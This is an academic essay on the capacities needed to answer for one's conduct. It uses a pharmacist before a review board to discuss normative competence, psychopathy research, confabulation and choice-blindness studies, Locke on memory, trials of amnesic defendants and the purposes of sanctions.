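The pharmacist cannot justify halving the dose unless she understands the standards the board will judge her by. Philosophers use the term "normative competence" for this understanding and the ability to act on it. On R. Jay Wallace's well-known account in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), a morally responsible person is able to grasp and apply moral reasons and to control her conduct in light of them.

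People keep these powers even when they fail to use them. If the pharmacist knew why she should call the doctor but didn't bother because it was nearly lunchtime, she had both powers. A person with a severe compulsion may fully understand the reasons but lack the control to act on them.

Wallace bases the requirement on fairness. *Feeling Good*, a review in First Things, quotes his plan to work out the conditions of responsibility by asking when it would be fair to hold people responsible. Fairness depends mainly on the powers the pharmacist had when she changed the dose, so she could fail Wallace's requirement and still be able to answer at the hearing. Suppose she changed the dose during a psychotic episode and has since recovered. She can now tell the board that she was unable to weigh reasons at the time. That is a good answer, and she is in the answering role when she gives it, although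 it would be unfair to blame her.

### Knowing a rule, seeing its point and caring about it

Suppose the hospital has a rule that pharmacists must telephone the prescriber before they change a dose. A new pharmacist can recite the rule without knowing what it is for. She sees its point once she realises that the prescriber may know things that are not in the laboratory report, such as the size of the clot. She cares about the rule if she is at least a little motivated to call even when she is busy and the telephone is across the room.

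Knowing that the rule exists is not enough for the answering role, because the board will soon ask about more than its wording. It might ask whether a voicemail would have been enough, or what should happen if the doctor is operating and the next dose is due in ten minutes. Justifying an action often means arguing that the case was an exception, and someone who can only recite the rule cannot do that. Caring about the rule does not seem necessary. A cynical pharmacist who thinks it is a nuisance can still answer the board by explaining what the rule protects and why she believed it did not apply that afternoon, though the board may think less of her.

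So the role seems to require an understanding of what the standards are for, but not a commitment to them. But some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand the point of a moral standard without caring about it. They would say that a man who is completely unmoved by other people's pain doesn't see why it is wrong to hurt them, even if he knows that everyone calls it wrong.

### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

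David Shoemaker argues that different capacities matter for different kinds of responsibility. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), he distinguished the three kinds named in the title, and he developed the theory in his book *Responsibility from the Margins*. The table follows Talbert's (2016) description of the theory in a review of the book.

| Shoemaker's term | What other people assess | Their typical responses | Capacity required |
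|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | A person's character | Admiration or disdain | To have cares and commitments that one's conduct can express |
| Answerability | Her judgment | Approval or disapproval | To compare the reasons for an act with the reasons against it |
| Accountability | Her regard for others | Gratitude or anger | To empathise, by seeing others' concerns as possible reasons or by feeling what they feel |

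Shoemaker uses "accountability" to mean being a fitting target of anger and similar responses, which is much narrower than the relation between an actor and a forum. His theory allows a person to be responsible in one way and not in another. He suggests that some autistic people can compare reasons well but have difficulty with empathy, which makes them answerable but not accountable in his sense. The reverse may be true of some people with mild intellectual disabilities. It may be unfair to criticise such a person's poor judgment but fair to ask her to feel what she has done to someone.

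Angela Smith thinks answerability covers all of this. In a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) argues that to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. The demand makes sense only for things that reflect a person's judgments about reasons, so nobody has to justify her height. According to Smith, attributability without answerability is not a form of responsibility. Her example is a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who stays indoors for fear of contamination. The disorder explains much of what she does, but we don't call her a coward, because we don't think she is answerable for it.

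Smith also denies that accountability is a separate kind of responsibility. Shoemaker had contrasted two cases. In one, George gives his wife Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, and she is disappointed. In the other, he has affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker took the two reactions to show two kinds of responsibility. Smith imagines that Martha finally loses her temper about the flowers. George has not changed, so it is hard to see how her outburst could make him responsible in a new way. On Smith's view, the affairs are simply a more serious failing.

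Smith is persuasive about George, but George can both compare reasons and empathise, so his case doesn't show whether someone could have one capacity without the other. Shoemaker's better evidence comes from people who seem to have only one of them, and it depends on whether the psychological descriptions of those people are accurate.

A review board does not have to settle this dispute. It mainly asks why the pharmacist halved the dose instead of ringing the doctor. To answer, she must be able to compare reasons, as Shoemaker's answerability requires, but she does not have to feel what the patient felt.

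### What psychopaths understand

Psychopathy is the obvious test case for whether a person can understand standards without caring about them. Clinicians usually diagnose it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which covers traits such as superficial charm, habitual lying, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy or guilt. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and the cut-off for diagnosis is conventional. People with the diagnosis can generally argue and plan, and they can say which acts are wrong, but it is an open question whether they understand what it means to call an act wrong.

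In 1995 the psychologist James Blair published what became the main evidence that psychopaths do not distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. He compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten offenders low in psychopathy, using a task that developmental psychologists had designed for children. He described eight incidents at a school, half of them moral wrongs such as hitting another child and half breaches of convention such as talking in class. For each, he asked whether the act was permissible and whether it would still be permissible if the teacher allowed it. The offenders low in psychopathy treated the moral wrongs as acts a teacher could not make acceptable, unlike the breaches of convention, while the psychopathic offenders did not distinguish between the two.

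Oddly, they erred by being too strict, tending to say that even breaches of convention would still be wrong if the teacher allowed them. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. If he was right, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) points out that the same answers could also mean that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

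Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to pretend. They gave a version of the task to 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with healthy people outside prison. They told the participants that half of the listed acts were wrong even without a rule against them, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, but some components of psychopathy did, as did other variables, including intelligence.

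Levy objects that this change made the task easier, since people then knew how many acts belonged in each group. He also thinks the prisoners in the new study had to predict what most people would think was wrong, whereas Blair had asked prisoners for their own views. An anthropologist can predict which acts a society will condemn without sharing any of its beliefs. Levy predicts that, with better questions and no reason to pretend, psychopaths would deny that some of these rules bind them. This prediction still needs to be tested.

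Larger reviews have found small differences at most. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at .16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at .10 with less developed moral reasoning on tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Even the larger correlation means psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The analysis did not include the task Blair used, so it does not settle the argument about his result, but it makes a general inability to understand morality look unlikely.

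There is more evidence of a difference in what people say they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that, among 102 students asked about moral dilemmas, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm someone for a greater benefit, but no more likely to call doing so acceptable. This fits the idea that psychopaths grasp moral reasons but are less moved by them, though students' answers about imaginary dilemmas are weak evidence about serious offenders.

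Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study, nevertheless doubts that psychopaths fully understand morality. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes later work in which he and his collaborators measured prisoners' split-second reactions to words such as "murder". Such words automatically triggered a negative response in prisoners low in psychopathy. The response was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they reacted normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. The experiment cleverly avoids the problem that prisoners might lie, but his conclusion goes well beyond what it shows. A judge who has tried murderers for thirty years may no longer flinch at the word but still understand why murder is wrong.

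### What the conflicting results mean for the theories

How much these results matter depends on what a theory requires. Litton (2008) explains in *Responsibility status of the psychopath* that psychopaths are a disputed case between philosophers who think a general capacity for practical reasoning is enough for moral responsibility and those who also require a grasp of moral reasons. Philosophers in the first group can hold most psychopaths responsible whichever experiment is right. The evidence matters a great deal to Wallace and others in the second group, because Blair's result seemed to give them a clear case of a rational adult who can't grasp moral reasons, and the later studies make that case much less clear.

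Shoemaker's position depends less on Blair's work. In *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that the distinction cannot settle whether psychopaths are morally or criminally responsible. Levy gives examples of how untidy the distinction is: a boxer can waive his right not to be punched, and pinching someone is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance in the rush hour. Shoemaker allows disdain for a psychopath's cruelty, but thinks psychopaths lack the empathy that would make them fitting targets for anger and have trouble seeing other people's interests as reasons. His view would be weaker if those deficits turned out to be slight. Talbert's view does not depend on the results of either task, since he thinks blame can be fitting even when the wrongdoer cannot respond to it.

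Levy argues that psychopaths would deserve less blame even if they understood morality. He thinks that they have trouble imagining themselves in the past and future, and therefore do not fully grasp what it is to be a person. He concludes that they can intend a harm that happens to befall a person, but not a harm to a person as such. If this argument succeeds, it reduces the blame psychopaths deserve, but it does not show that they are unable to answer questions.

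The disagreement also affects theories of moral judgment. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, notes that philosophers have used psychopaths' supposed incapacity to argue both that moral judgment depends on emotion and that it depends on reason. If psychopaths judge much as other people do, they support neither argument.

Suppose the pharmacist is a psychopath who did not ring the doctor because she finds doctors tedious. She can still report the kidney result, explain what the telephone rule protects and say whether a voicemail would have satisfied it. She may have worked this out by studying what her colleagues care about, as an anthropologist would, but the board can test her answers against the records and against further cases. She might also lie about her reasons, but the board faces that risk with everyone, and a person who lies in answer to a question has usually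 understood it. On the present evidence, most psychopaths can probably fill the answering role before a board of this kind.

### Children and the growth of the capacity

Very young children do well on the task that Blair's psychopathic offenders failed. From about age three, they tend to say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Sackris recounts the psychologist Elliot Turiel's interview with a five-year-old boy, who said that a school's permission would not make it all right to hit people, because hitting hurts them. The boy had no objection to a school letting children go naked on warm days, "because it is the rule."

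The boy knows a rule, sees its point and can give a reason for it, but nobody would call him before a disciplinary tribunal. He can probably manage one reason at a time, but he would struggle to weigh a rule against an emergency, or to stop himself hitting a friend who had taken his toy. In the Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Barbara Herman compares moral competence to literacy, which she treats as both a skill and a standard we expect adults to meet. A child who can read a picture book has some of the skill, but not enough for us to ask him to sign a lease.

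Children raise a harder problem for the capacity requirement because adults demand reasons from them before they can really give any. The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks these demands are how people learn to give reasons. In *Scaffolding Agency* (2019), she argues that reactive attitudes such as resentment help to develop and maintain the capacities that make someone a responsible agent. When a father asks his son why he hit his sister, he treats the boy as slightly more capable than he is. The boy says that she took his toy car, and the father asks what else he could have done about it. After hundreds of such conversations, the boy begins to ask himself that question. McGeer thinks adults need this support too. For example, a pharmacist who hasn't been asked for her reasons in ten years may well have become worse at having them.

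Even if being held to account produces the capacity, as McGeer argues, a person needs some capacity to begin with. The father's question helps only because the boy can already follow some of it and can learn from the reply. Questioning an infusion pump every evening would never make it able to answer. McGeer in effect replaces a fixed threshold with a requirement that the person be able to respond to being held to account and improve.

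She does give us reason to think that people can meet the requirement to different degrees, and that their prospect of meeting it later also matters. It can make sense to ask a child, or a trainee pharmacist in her first week, for reasons they can't quite give yet, but it would be wrong to attach the usual consequences to a poor answer. The father may send his son to say sorry, and the hospital may give the trainee a supervisor, but dismissing her because she could not yet defend a dosing decision would penalise her for lacking an ability that the questions were meant to build.

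The same test applies to psychopaths. Sinnott-Armstrong reports that intensive behavioural programmes show some promise in reducing the harm psychopaths do, without curing them. But people can learn to behave better just to gain rewards, so better behaviour alone is not enough on McGeer's view. We would have reason to hold psychopaths to account as we do children only if they also became better at recognising and using the reasons behind the rules.

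### Does a professional or legal forum need less?

A moral demand, as Watson and Darwall describe it, requires the wrongdoer to recognise that someone has a claim on him. A professional tribunal can require less. Its standards are written down, and a pharmacist can learn their purpose much as she learns how a drug works. She must also understand that the profession's rules entitle the tribunal to question her, but she need not believe that the rules deserve her respect. A chess player can likewise see that it is his opponent's move without caring about chess.

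The difference is easy to exaggerate, because professional codes are full of terms such as "reasonable care" and "the patient's best interests". A pharmacist cannot apply these terms just by looking them up, because she also needs some sense of what matters to patients, even if she does not care about it herself. Reciting the code would therefore help her as little before a tribunal as before the review board.

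Criminal courts are harder to classify. Anyone who can follow a statute can know that the law forbids an act, and some philosophers think this knowledge is enough for at least some responsibility. But in many jurisdictions a defendant has an insanity defence if a mental disorder left him unable to appreciate that his act was wrong, and Sinnott-Armstrong stresses that lawyers distinguish appreciating this from merely knowing it. He thinks courts should find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them securely for treatment. American courts generally hold them responsible. Shaw, in *Legal Responsibility*, proposes that courts decide case by case, since the evidence may sometimes raise a reasonable doubt about a particular defendant. That is more sensible than a single rule for everyone with the diagnosis, because the group differences are small and inconsistent.

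The insanity defence concerns the defendant's state of mind at the time of the act, and whether it would be fair to convict him. He could spend two days in the witness box lucidly explaining why he did it, and the court could still find that at the time he did not appreciate that it was wrong.

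## Giving an account of one's own conduct

To give an account, a person has to say what they did and why, which they may be unable to do even if they understand the standards perfectly. At her hearing, the pharmacist has to establish what happened, for example that she opened the laboratory report at ten past three, halved the dose two minutes later and did not ring the doctor. She also has to explain why she did it, defend it by a standard, and revise her account when the board's questions require it. If a board member produces a label showing that the blood sample was a week old, the pharmacist must either withdraw her claim that the result was reliable or explain why she trusted it anyway.

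We normally assume that nobody knows better than she does why she halved the dose. She may not be the best person for the rest of this work. The dispensing log may show what happened more accurately than she remembers it, and a colleague who never met the patient could defend the dose.

### Explaining and justifying

People explain an act by saying what led them to do it, and justify it by saying what counted in favour of it. In the original case, the poor kidney function both led the person to act and counted in favour of the act.

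A person can fully explain her conduct without justifying it. Suppose the pharmacist was at the end of a double shift and, in her tiredness, read the kidney result of the patient in the next bed. If she admits this to the board, she fully explains the lower dose but does not justify it.

Suppose she meant to leave the dose alone but lowered it by pressing the wrong key. This patient's kidneys happened to be failing, and the guideline recommends half the dose in such cases. The lower dose is still justified, but the justification had nothing to do with why she entered it. Or suppose she saw the kidney result and knew what it meant, but changed the dose because she enjoyed overruling that doctor. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason.

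The board needs the pharmacist's justification to decide whether the patient should have had the lower dose. It relies more on her explanation to decide whether she should go on working unsupervised, because someone who arrives at the right dose by pressing the wrong key will probably get the next one wrong. A pharmacist who has a good justification will be tempted to offer it as her explanation, and she may sincerely believe that it is.

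### How well people know their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case that people are often wrong about why they act as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce their judgments and choices. In one experiment, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have mattered, virtually all of them denied it.

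Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons judge what would plausibly cause a person to choose as they did, much as an onlooker would, rather than looking inward and finding the reasons there. As evidence, they reported that people who merely heard an experiment described often gave the same reasons as those who had taken part. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a pharmacist who says she halved the dose because of the kidney result may only be telling the board what pharmacists generally think would make someone halve a dose.

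However, agreement with onlookers is weak evidence that people don't know their own reasons. A driver and a passer-by will both say that the driver stopped because the light was red, but the driver still knows why she stopped. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objected to this comparison. It called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and argued that their results could reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted to hear. Ben Newell and David Shanks later questioned the stockings result itself. A shopper who works from left to right, and prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, will often end up with the right-most pair. She would be right to deny that she chose it for its position, although its position helps to predict her choice. Other psychologists reanalysed one of the follow-up experiments and found clear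 signs that people did know what had influenced them. So the 1977 article is good evidence that people can be sincerely mistaken about their reasons, but not that they usually are.

According to Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, no experimental programme had carried this work forward, despite its fame. They had developed a method for doing so that avoids one of the main difficulties, because the experimenter knows for certain that some of the reasons people give are wrong.

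In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and had them point to the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

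Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the switches, even counting those who said only afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other cases they usually explained a choice they had not made. One participant said "I like earrings", though the woman in the photograph actually chosen was not wearing any. The researchers compared these explanations with the ones people gave for their real choices and found no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it. This is reassuring, but one might want further evidence, since research in this field gives reason to doubt people's accounts of themselves.

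The same researchers later got similar results with other kinds of choice. Supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and then sampled their supposed choice again after the experimenters had secretly swapped the contents. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of the moral opinions people had just recorded. Of 160 participants, 69 per cent missed at least one of two reversals, and many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said. Defending a moral opinion is closer to answering to a review board than explaining a preference for a face or a jam is.

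Even so, little was at stake in any of these choices. Johansson and colleagues do not doubt that people can form "very specific and detailed prior intentions", and claim only that we should not take this for granted in everyday decisions. A pharmacist has trained for years to make decisions about doses, and she would probably notice if someone reversed one. A person who invents a reason for a choice she never made may also still know the reasons for her real choices. The most important result for a forum is that the invented explanations sounded just like the others, so a board can't judge whether the pharmacist's explanation is true by how confident and detailed it is.

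### Owning a reason

A realistic requirement for the answering role is that the pharmacist can offer a reason as her own, defend it, and give it up if the evidence goes against it. Requiring her to know what really moved her would be less realistic, because many people would sometimes fail to meet that requirement without anyone noticing, including themselves.

The board can test her reason against the log and her other patients. If the log shows that she opened the kidney result after she changed the dose, it can't have been why she made the change, even if she sincerely believes it was. If six other patients had equally poor results that month and she left their doses alone, then either the kidney result wasn't her reason or she has to explain what was different about the six. A pharmacist who gives the board a reason commits herself to more than a shopper who says she likes the bitterness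 of grapefruit jam, because the pharmacist can expect the board to hold her to that reason in other cases.

A person answering for her conduct must be able to correct her account as well as defend her reasons. If any defensible reason would do, the pharmacist could offer the best available justification as her explanation, and the board would never find out about the wrong key. When she gives an explanation, she claims that it is true, so she must be able to recognize that a record contradicts it and revise it for that reason. She can do this without any special insight into her own mind. People often do it when a friend reminds them that they had decided to leave the party before the argument started.

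If the pharmacist knew about the kidney result and also enjoyed overruling the doctor, no log will show which of the two made her act. The board should therefore be cautious about her account of her motives, and rely more on whether the dose was right and how she has behaved in similar cases. It should be especially cautious if it wants to prevent the next error. A hospital that believes a sincere but false explanation may retrain all its pharmacists in kidney function when it should have redesigned the keyboard. The same risk would arise with an AI system whose stated reasons did not match what had produced its output.

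### Locke on memory and accountability

The board also assumes that the pharmacist at the hearing is the person who changed the dose. According to John Locke, this depends on whether she is conscious of having done it. In a chapter added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, Locke called "person" a "forensic term", one we use to assign actions, and the credit or blame for them, to whoever must answer for them. It applies only to intelligent agents who can be subject to a law and who can be happy or miserable. Such an agent is accountable for a past action because she is conscious of it as her own. Many readers have taken this consciousness to be memory. On this reading, if the pharmacist could not remember changing the dose, she would be the same human being who changed it but not the same person.

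Locke knew that courts punish a man for what he did when drunk even if he remembers nothing about it. He defended the practice on the ground that courts cannot tell real forgetting from pretence. The prosecution can prove what the man did, but he cannot prove that he was unconscious of it. Locke thought it reasonable to suppose that on Judgment Day, when God would know the truth about everyone, "no one shall be made to answer for what he knows nothing of".

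The standard objection to Locke's test comes from Thomas Reid, who in 1785 imagined a boy flogged for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer, who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. Later he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, so the general must be the same person as the boy. But the test also implies that he is not, because he has forgotten the flogging.

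Philosophers usually repair the theory by allowing chains of memories. The general is then the same person as the boy because he remembers being someone who remembered the flogging. On this version, people remain accountable for many things they have forgotten, provided they remembered them for a while.

Joseph Butler had raised a different objection in 1736. He argued that a person can only really remember doing something if she did it, so memory presupposes that she is the same person and cannot be what makes her the same person. This seems to me the more damaging objection for accountability. It suggests that the pharmacist's memory is evidence that she changed the dose, and a forum can have other evidence, such as her login and the testimony of the technician who stood beside her. Locke was still right that an accountable person has to be able to regard an action as her own, but she can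 do that either because she remembers it or because the evidence convinces her that she did it.

### Defendants with no memory of the crime

Courts have had to decide whether to try people who say they cannot remember the alleged crime. Tysse (2005) reports in *The Right to an "Imperfect" Trial* that almost a third of people accused of violent crimes in the United States, and nearly half of accused murderers, claim some form of amnesia. Researchers presume that at least a fifth of such claims are false.

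In 1959 Guenter Podola faced trial in London for the capital murder of a police officer. His counsel argued that the court could not try him because fear during a violent arrest had erased his memory of the killing. Brown (1960), in the case note *R. v. Podola*, describes this as the first recorded English case in which the defence relied on memory loss to prevent a trial. After nine days on the preliminary issues, a jury decided that the amnesia was not genuine, and Podola was then tried, convicted and hanged. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that even genuine amnesia would not have prevented the trial, since a man in that condition could still plead to the charge and understand the proceedings.

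Brown thought this was unjust. A defendant with no memory of the events can follow his trial only as a spectator, knowing just what he sees and hears in the courtroom. The prosecution had warned that if amnesia were a bar to trial, drunk and concussed drivers would escape it. Brown replied that this assumed they were guilty. A concussed driver might have driven recklessly because a passenger was threatening him, and the passenger might have slipped away after the crash.

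Podola is an awkward test of the principle because the jury thought he was faking his amnesia. Nobody doubted the amnesia of Robert Wilson, the defendant in the D.C. Circuit's *Wilson v. United States* (1968). One evening in October 1964, two men in Washington stole a car at gunpoint, robbed a pharmacy and crashed into a tree during a police chase. One of the men in the car died. The other, Wilson, fractured his skull and was unconscious for three weeks. He permanently lost all memory from the afternoon of the robberies until he woke up, but his mind was otherwise normal and he understood the charges. A judge sitting without a jury convicted him.

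The appeals court held that amnesia could make a trial unfair but did not automatically bar one. It sent the case back for the trial judge to determine how far amnesia had kept Wilson from helping his lawyer and testifying. The judge also had to consider whether the defence could reconstruct the events from other evidence, whether the prosecution had helped it, and how strong the prosecution's case was. If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defence with his memory intact, the judge had to presume that he would have. If a retrial could not cure the unfairness, the court would dismiss the charges.

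Judge Leventhal agreed to this order but would have let the conviction stand. He saw no important difference between a man who was too drunk to remember his crime and one who "ran into a tree ten minutes later". He thought either could rightly be held to account if the evidence of what he did was clear. Judge Fahy dissented, arguing that Wilson was mentally absent from the whole period, so trying him was very much like trying him in his absence. He argued that a further hearing could not help because Wilson would be no better able to assist his lawyer there.

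Other American courts have mostly taken a simpler approach. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* (2007) reports that no other federal appeals court requires the special review after trial, and that none treats amnesia as a bar to trial in itself. Courts are reluctant partly because false claims of amnesia are common, but that reason does not apply to a case like Wilson's, in which the government accepted that the amnesia was real.

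### Records in place of memory

Suppose that the pharmacist crashes her car on the way home and loses all memory of the day on which she changed the dose. The board can still learn what she did from the log, perhaps better than it could have learned it from her before the crash. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* points out that a durable document keeps an account in its original form, whereas memory fades. A judicial passage in Robert Sharp's *Evidence based on recollection* (2021) warns that people also revise their memories of past beliefs to fit their present ones, and that litigation gives witnesses a stake in one version of events. Both dangers are greatest when the board asks why she acted, because by the time of the hearing she knows that the patient was harmed.

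The pharmacist can also work out a probable reason for halving the dose. If she opened the kidney result two minutes beforehand, and she knows she always checks kidney function before releasing this drug, she can tell the board that the result was very likely her reason. A colleague could make much the same inference, but only the pharmacist can accept the reason as her own and answer for the other cases it applies to. If Nisbett and Wilson are even partly right, people with good memories sometimes infer their reasons in a similar way.

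She cannot supply anything that left no trace. For example, the doctor may have stopped her in the corridor and told her to halve the dose. Leventhal gave a similar example, in which Wilson's companion had forced him to take part. Leventhal dismissed it as a bare possibility, which was probably right on the evidence, but the companion was dead and Wilson was the only other person who could have known. A fair forum should therefore give the actor the benefit of the doubt where a missing memory might have contained a defence. The D.C. Circuit's presumption does this. A Scottish judge also allowed for it, remarking that proven loss of memory may raise doubts that lead a jury to acquit. A 1969 judgment on PacLII, a database of Pacific law, repeats the remark.

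The pharmacist can defend the dose without remembering the day in question. She can argue that anyone with that result in front of her should have halved it, and accept that she did. She can also take questions and dispute the evidence. Fahy's comparison with a trial in the defendant's absence therefore seems too strong, although he was right that Wilson had lost something no document could fully restore.

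Answering questions does require another kind of memory. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, discusses John M, a defendant whose short-term memory was seriously impaired. The trial judge told the jury that he did not have to remember the events behind the charges, but that he had to be able to understand questions, apply his mind to them and convey his answers. The judge added that defendants normally have pencil and paper to note points as they arise. The jury found John M fit for trial, and the Court of Appeal approved the directions. Notes can make up for much forgetting during a hearing, but they would not help a person who forgot each question before he could begin to answer it.

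## Facing judgment and consequences

Once the pharmacist has answered the board's questions, she still has to face its judgment. Suppose the board accepts the dose but finds that she was careless not to ring the doctor. It could reprimand her, send her for retraining, tell her to apologise to the patient's family or ask the regulator to withdraw her licence. If accountability requires possible consequences, as Bovens holds, then consequences must be able to affect the party in the answering role. The capacities this requires depend on the purpose of the consequences.

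### Five purposes and what each requires

A penalty deters the pharmacist only if she wants to avoid it, foresees it and can change what she does because of it. She therefore needs interests that a penalty can harm, and enough foresight to connect the call she does not make this afternoon with a hearing next month. But the board can also penalise one person to deter others. If she is retiring tomorrow, striking her off may still lead her younger colleagues to make such calls. As with the mock trial of the pump, a deterrent effect does not show that the penalised party could answer for anything.

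The pharmacist may lose no money or rank when she is reprimanded. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment differs from mere penalties, such as parking tickets, because it expresses condemnation. People can express condemnation of anything, including a portrait of a dictator. R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, holds that punishment should communicate censure to the offender, which requires an offender who can understand it. The pharmacist has to understand what the board is criticising and by what standard if the board wants to tell her that she did wrong, but not if it only wants to reassure the public.

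Repairing the harm requires resources. The hospital's insurer can compensate the patient, just as a court can pay a claimant from the sale of a ship, and neither payment depends on anyone's understanding. Teaching requires an actor who can learn from the experience and retain the lesson. The experience need not be unpleasant, and the pharmacist might enjoy her retraining.

The only requirement for removing someone's power is that somebody can take it away. The regulator could strike the pharmacist off while she was unconscious, and patients would be just as safe from her. Likewise, an election can remove a minister who never understands why she lost. Bovens and colleagues observe that voters and politicians in large democracies have almost no opportunity to talk to each other, which makes the chance to vote politicians out more important.

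Taking away someone's power is part of holding them to account only when it follows a judgment on what they did. A regulator that withdraws a pharmacist's licence because she has gone blind, without finding any fault in her conduct, is not holding her to account.

### Must the actor be able to suffer?

Some philosophers think that more is necessary. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007), for example, that we could not hold an autonomous weapon responsible, because we could not punish something that cannot suffer. A similar argument about accountability would run as follows:

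1. A party is accountable only if a forum can sanction it.
2. To sanction a party is to make it suffer.
3. So a forum cannot sanction a party that is unable to suffer.
4. So a party that is unable to suffer cannot be accountable.

Dismissal is a problem for the claim that sanctions work by causing suffering. If the pharmacist hates her job and feels only relief when the hospital dismisses her, the hospital has still sanctioned her, since she has lost her salary and a good reference. Someone who accepts the claim could reply that she might have suffered, but dismissal seems to be a sanction because it sets back her interests, which is why the hospital does not have to ask how she feels. H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment also covers her case, because it requires consequences "normally considered unpleasant" but does not require this particular person to mind them.

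People can also be worse off without feeling it, for instance when colleagues slander them behind their backs. Whether something with no feelings at all could have interests is much more controversial, and the answer matters for companies and AI systems.

Loss of a licence is a clearer counterexample. The regulator takes the licence away mainly to protect patients, and this protects them whether the pharmacist is devastated or indifferent. If a drug had left her incapable of distress, the regulator would presumably still think it could discipline her.

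Suppose instead that the board orders her to correct the patient's record and write to the doctor. The order achieves its purpose once she has done both, even if nobody has suffered. Compulsory correction raises a different difficulty, because an engineer can also correct a pump. Afterwards the pump delivers the right dose, but it has not responded to any finding. The pharmacist differs because she can understand the board's finding that the record was wrong and correct it for that reason.

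Rewards cast doubt on the claim that accountability requires sanctions. A board that could commend pharmacists but never penalise them would still give them something to gain from a good account of their conduct. Withholding a commendation is a mild sanction if the pharmacist wants one, but wanting something is a much less demanding capacity than being able to suffer.

The argument fails as it stands, but a weaker version seems right. The prospect of consequences can influence what an actor does only if something matters to the actor, though this need not be its own welfare. A pharmacist who cares nothing for her career may care a great deal about getting doses right, and a finding that she got one wrong will affect her more than a fine would. If nothing mattered to an actor, a forum could still take away its powers or have someone correct it, but could not deter or reward it.

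### How people behave when they expect to be judged

Much of the effect of consequences comes from people anticipating them. Bovens and colleagues describe two theories of how this happens. According to principal–agent theory, agents pursue their own goals, and the principal they act for controls them through monitoring and sanctions. Researchers testing this theory often find that agents are much less opportunistic than it assumes. The social contingency model, from social psychology, instead emphasises that people want the approval of those who will judge them and adjust their decisions to what they expect others to accept.

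In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experimental research. In most of these experiments, being accountable meant little more than expecting to justify one's views to someone. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that this expectation makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly special conditions. Before forming an opinion, people have to learn that they will be accountable, and they must not know what the audience thinks. They also have to believe that the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, is interested in how they reached their judgment rather than in a particular outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

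A 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock shows why it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read the evidence in a murder case, with the incriminating material either first or last. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, as did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. Participants who were told before reading did not make this mistake.

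In a later experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their opinions on political questions. Participants who knew the views of the person they would answer to tended to shift towards those views. Participants who did not know considered more objections to their own position, but if they had already committed themselves, they mostly looked for arguments in its favour. A pharmacist who knows that the board's chair favours low doses may therefore start lowering doses to please the chair. A pharmacist who first hears of the board after the clot has moved will be tempted to defend herself instead of looking for her mistake.

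More effort does not guarantee a better judgment either. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades and found that irrelevant details about the students distorted the predictions more when people expected to justify them. These people may have felt obliged to use all the information they had been given.

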